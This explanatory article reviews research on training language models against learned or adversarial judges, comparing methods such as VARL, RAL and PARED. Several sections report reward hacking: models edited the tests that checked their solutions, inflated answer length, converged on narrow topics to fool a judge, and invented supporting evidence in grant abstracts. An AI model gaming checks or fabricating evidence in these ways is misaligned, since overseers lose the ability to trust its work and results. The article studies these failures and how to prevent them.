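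On Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, RARO solved 54.4% of problems, compared with 40.7% for SFT and 57.7% for training with verifiable rewards. On harder mathematics, its largest model (7 billion parameters) got 57.5% right, compared with 42.3% for SFT and 66.2% for verifiable rewards. For poetry, where no program can check the answer, GPT-5 picked RARO's poem over the expert's in 25% of comparisons, versus 5.9% for SFT.

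*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) restores the verifier. Its method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), multiplies the judge's score by the verifier's score of 1 or 0, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks. On bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the model's edits about as small as people's. Training with only the tests as the reward also improved accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to in its prompt.

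VARL also helped when the verifier had a loophole. In Countdown-Code, the model submits a solution with the file that tests it, and it can cheat by changing the test. After SFT, models trained on the test result alone ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. VARL cut this to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of its demonstrations contained cheating. But training on the judge's score alone hardly improved accuracy on either task, so the model still needs the verifier's reward to learn to solve problems, while the judge influences how it solves them.

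### Reference answers and nothing else

Bou and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about judges. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the only reward is the score from a judge, a separate model that can be much larger than the one it trains. The judge answers with a single token, A or B, without any reasoning of its own. If it becomes too accurate, the program skips some of the judge's updates so that the other model can catch up.

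They tried RAL on five tasks:

- Multiplying two four-digit numbers.
- Countdown-Code, with the editable test.
- Working out a molecule's formula from a line of text that describes its structure. For example, "CCO" is ethanol, or C₂H₆O.
- Writing abstracts of research papers. All the references were biomedical, but the prompt didn't mention this.
- Writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only the title.

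A program can check the first three, but RAL used it only to measure the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the judge's size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Verifiable reward | SFT | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 93.8 | 0.5 | 86.1 (0.6) | 94.9 (4) |
| Countdown-Code | 85.8 | 44.9 | 71.8 (1.7) | 87.8 (32) |
| Molecular formula | 67.9 | 94.5 | 77.3 (8) | 81.6 (32) |

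With a large enough judge, RAL matched verifiable rewards on the first two tasks. Its small leads there are within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the baselines, which slightly favours it. On Countdown-Code, small judges stopped helping or made the model worse, and the largest needed 4,000 training steps to overtake the verifier.

A judge can teach multiplication without a right answer to check against because many wrong answers are easy to spot. The product of 4,137 and 2,956 has to end in 2 and be a little over 12 million, so a judge can reject most guesses without working out the whole product. The judge's scores also rose as answers got closer to the truth, which a reward of 1 or 0 can't do. This may explain the result on molecules, where the model started out weak. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, a verifier gives them all 0 and the model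 learns nothing, but the judge can still give the closest attempt the highest score. Even so, plain copying did best on the molecule task.

These three tasks also suit the method unusually well. When a question has one right answer and almost no room for style, distinguishing reference answers from the model's attempts is nearly the same as grading those attempts. The disagreement with VARL, where training with a judge alone produced almost no improvement, is only partly explained. VARL's judge was the same size as its model, but even RAL's smaller judge on Countdown-Code did far better than SFT. The two studies also used different models and demonstrations, and nobody has tested which of these differences was responsible.

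The writing tasks are closer to what people would want such a method for. On research abstracts, RAL's model learned to write almost entirely about biomedicine, and its abstracts stayed about as varied as they were at the start. The test on NIH grants used a 32-billion-parameter model and a 235-billion-parameter judge. Five leading language models compared real abstracts with generated ones and had to pick the generated one in each pair. They picked wrongly 35% of the time for RAL and at most 4% of the time for the alternatives, which included abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

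Human scientists picked wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they had been wrong 44% of the time before the training, and RAL's result has a margin of error of nine percentage points, so the improvement for human readers is uncertain.

Fooling a reader is also a dubious goal for a grant proposal. The model was given only the title, yet its later abstracts cited preliminary findings that supported their hypotheses. Real proposals contain such findings, so the judge rewards them, which encourages the model to invent evidence because it has no experiments to report. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both models real results to work from.

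### Eight features instead of a large judge

By contrast, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, kept the judge simple. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), reduces each answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the length, and five numbers for the mix of topics. The judge is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights that a person can read. The reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability that the answer is a demonstration.

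The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own judge, so the same feature could count differently for children than for adults. Training started from a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that could already follow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 800 unseen prompts. The table shows how often the trained model's answers won, excluding ties.

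| Training | From the instruction-tuned model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | – |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Starting from the instruction-tuned model, PARED did worse than copying the demonstrations, and no better than a reward that averaged two of the features without using the demonstrations. Starting after SFT, it did best, though its lead over DPO is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap. The result after SFT is more interesting because the model had already trained on the same demonstrations and still learned more from them. A likely reason is that SFT trains on GPT-5.1's text, while PARED corrects the model's own text.

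With only 500 demonstrations, PARED had a win rate of 64.6% when it started from the instruction-tuned model and 65.5% when it followed SFT, compared with 57.9% for SFT alone. The benefit was less consistent on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. There, adding PARED after SFT raised the win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but all of the gain came from the answers for children, and a plain average of the two scores, with no learned weights, reached 75.9%. So it isn't yet clear when learning the weights is worth the effort.

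### Is there a reward left at the end?

A sceptic could say that these methods only imitate and produce no reusable reward. A perfect judge stops giving any signal once the model matches the references, as GAIL's discriminator does.

The formula for *D* supports the sceptic, because the score measures how the model currently differs from the references, not how good dialogue is. When the model went from opening 10% of its stories with dialogue to 60%, the score for dialogue fell from 0.75 to 0.33, although the human writers had not changed.

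Cai and colleagues' learning rule has a similar problem, even if training works perfectly, because the reward describes the gap between the experts and the model it was learned with. If experts apologise in 60% of emails about late work and that model does so in 20%, then with β at 1 the ideal reward triples the weight of apologetic emails and halves the weight of the others. A second model that already apologises in half its emails will end up apologising in 86% of them under the same reward.

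Judges remain somewhat useful after training. The multiplication judge's accuracy fell close to chance, but its scores still tracked how far off an answer was. Cai and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each mathematics problem, then used the critic to choose one through a knockout tournament. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. The learned reward was useful here, though on the same kind of problem and with the same model as in training.

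PARED's simple judge did less well at this. Wiliński and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 answers from a different model, and the chosen answer beat a random alternative 58.2% of the time. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. They suspect that the 16 answers were too alike. They also tested the method on other models and data, but fitted a new judge each time. Those tests show that the method works in other settings, but not whether a single learned reward would.

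The objection is therefore mostly right, but it matters less for language models than for navigation, where every destination needs a new policy. A language model takes the prompt as input, so one policy covers every prompt, and these studies tested their models on prompts outside the training data. The objection matters more to people who want to inspect what the model learned to value, or to train a later model on the same goal. Among these methods, only PARED gives them a reward they can read.

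### Can the model game the judge?

A learned reward has loopholes like any other, and Wiliński and colleagues observed a model exploiting one. They fitted PARED's judge once, then kept it fixed while they trained the model. Length had a positive weight for both audiences, so the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. For adults, the length terms alone multiplied the judge's odds that an answer was a demonstration by about ten, ignoring their interactions with other features.

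By the end of training, the judge scored the model's answers above the real demonstrations about 92% of the time. Despite this high reward, the model won only 58.1% of comparisons against the original model, down from 79.0% for the SFT model it started from.

When the judge was regularly refitted on the model's latest answers, the average length stayed near 650 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8%. As soon as the model began to produce long answers, they stopped looking like demonstrations, so refitting changed the weights.

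Removing length from the features worked nearly as well. The win rate after SFT was 83.7% with a fixed judge and 84.6% with a refitted one. From the instruction-tuned start, the win rate with the refitted judge rose from 72.1% to 84.6%, higher than SFT's 79.0%. The weak result without SFT was therefore partly due to one badly chosen feature. Choosing features by hand brings back some of the difficulty of writing a reward by hand, though a mistake is easier to find among 44 weights than in a large neural network.

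Large judges have the same weakness. Bou and colleagues trained a model against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was shown a real abstract next to each generated one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. Damani and colleagues found that a judge given whole stories relied heavily on their length, even though it was trained continually. As a result, the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely. Giving the judge short summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier.

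Retraining the judge thus defends well against tricks that make the model's answers look different from the references. It can't help with faults that the references share, or with anything the judge isn't shown. It also makes training less stable. Damani and colleagues say they reduced the instability through engineering effort but did not eliminate it. RAL's success on grant abstracts repeatedly dropped and recovered.

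### Demonstrations and verdicts from other models

Despite its title, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* used no human demonstrations. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the demonstrations and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the rest. GAD is designed to copy a teacher model, and VARL's demonstrations for Countdown-Code came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Models can write thousands of consistent answers cheaply, but the reward then describes how another model behaves, including any habits people dislike. Learning from people is harder because they disagree and make mistakes. The best evidence from human text here comes from VARL's bug fixes and stories, RARO's poems and RAL's grant abstracts.

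Kim and colleagues simulated five demonstrators, each of whom could use one of five arithmetic tools and gave a wrong command for the other four. A reward learned from them by maximum entropy IRL preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one only 32% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Most of the demonstrators made each mistake, so the learned reward favored the mistakes. Kim and colleagues' own method, which relies on a limit on how bad each demonstrator can be, reached 70%. An adversarial judge has no such limit and would also reward a mistake that most of the references contain.

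Models also did much of the evaluation. PARED's win rates depend on the verdicts of a single model, which may favour a certain style, and its helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from a different model. The exception is RAL's grant task, where human scientists also judged the abstracts, but they and the model judges disagreed considerably about how convincing the abstracts were.

The trained models were also mostly small, with up to 4 billion parameters for PARED, 7 billion for RARO, 8 billion for VARL and 32 billion for RAL. A larger model might learn more from the same references, or it might be better at finding loopholes. RAL's results suggest that a larger model would need a very capable judge.

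None of these papers reports that a developer has used its method in a released model. Companies are interested in the research, since Cai has co-authors at Together AI, Bou and colleagues work at Edison Scientific, and Wulfmeier works at Google DeepMind. Developers don't publish everything about how they train their models, so some may use a judge of this kind, but these papers contain no evidence that any do.
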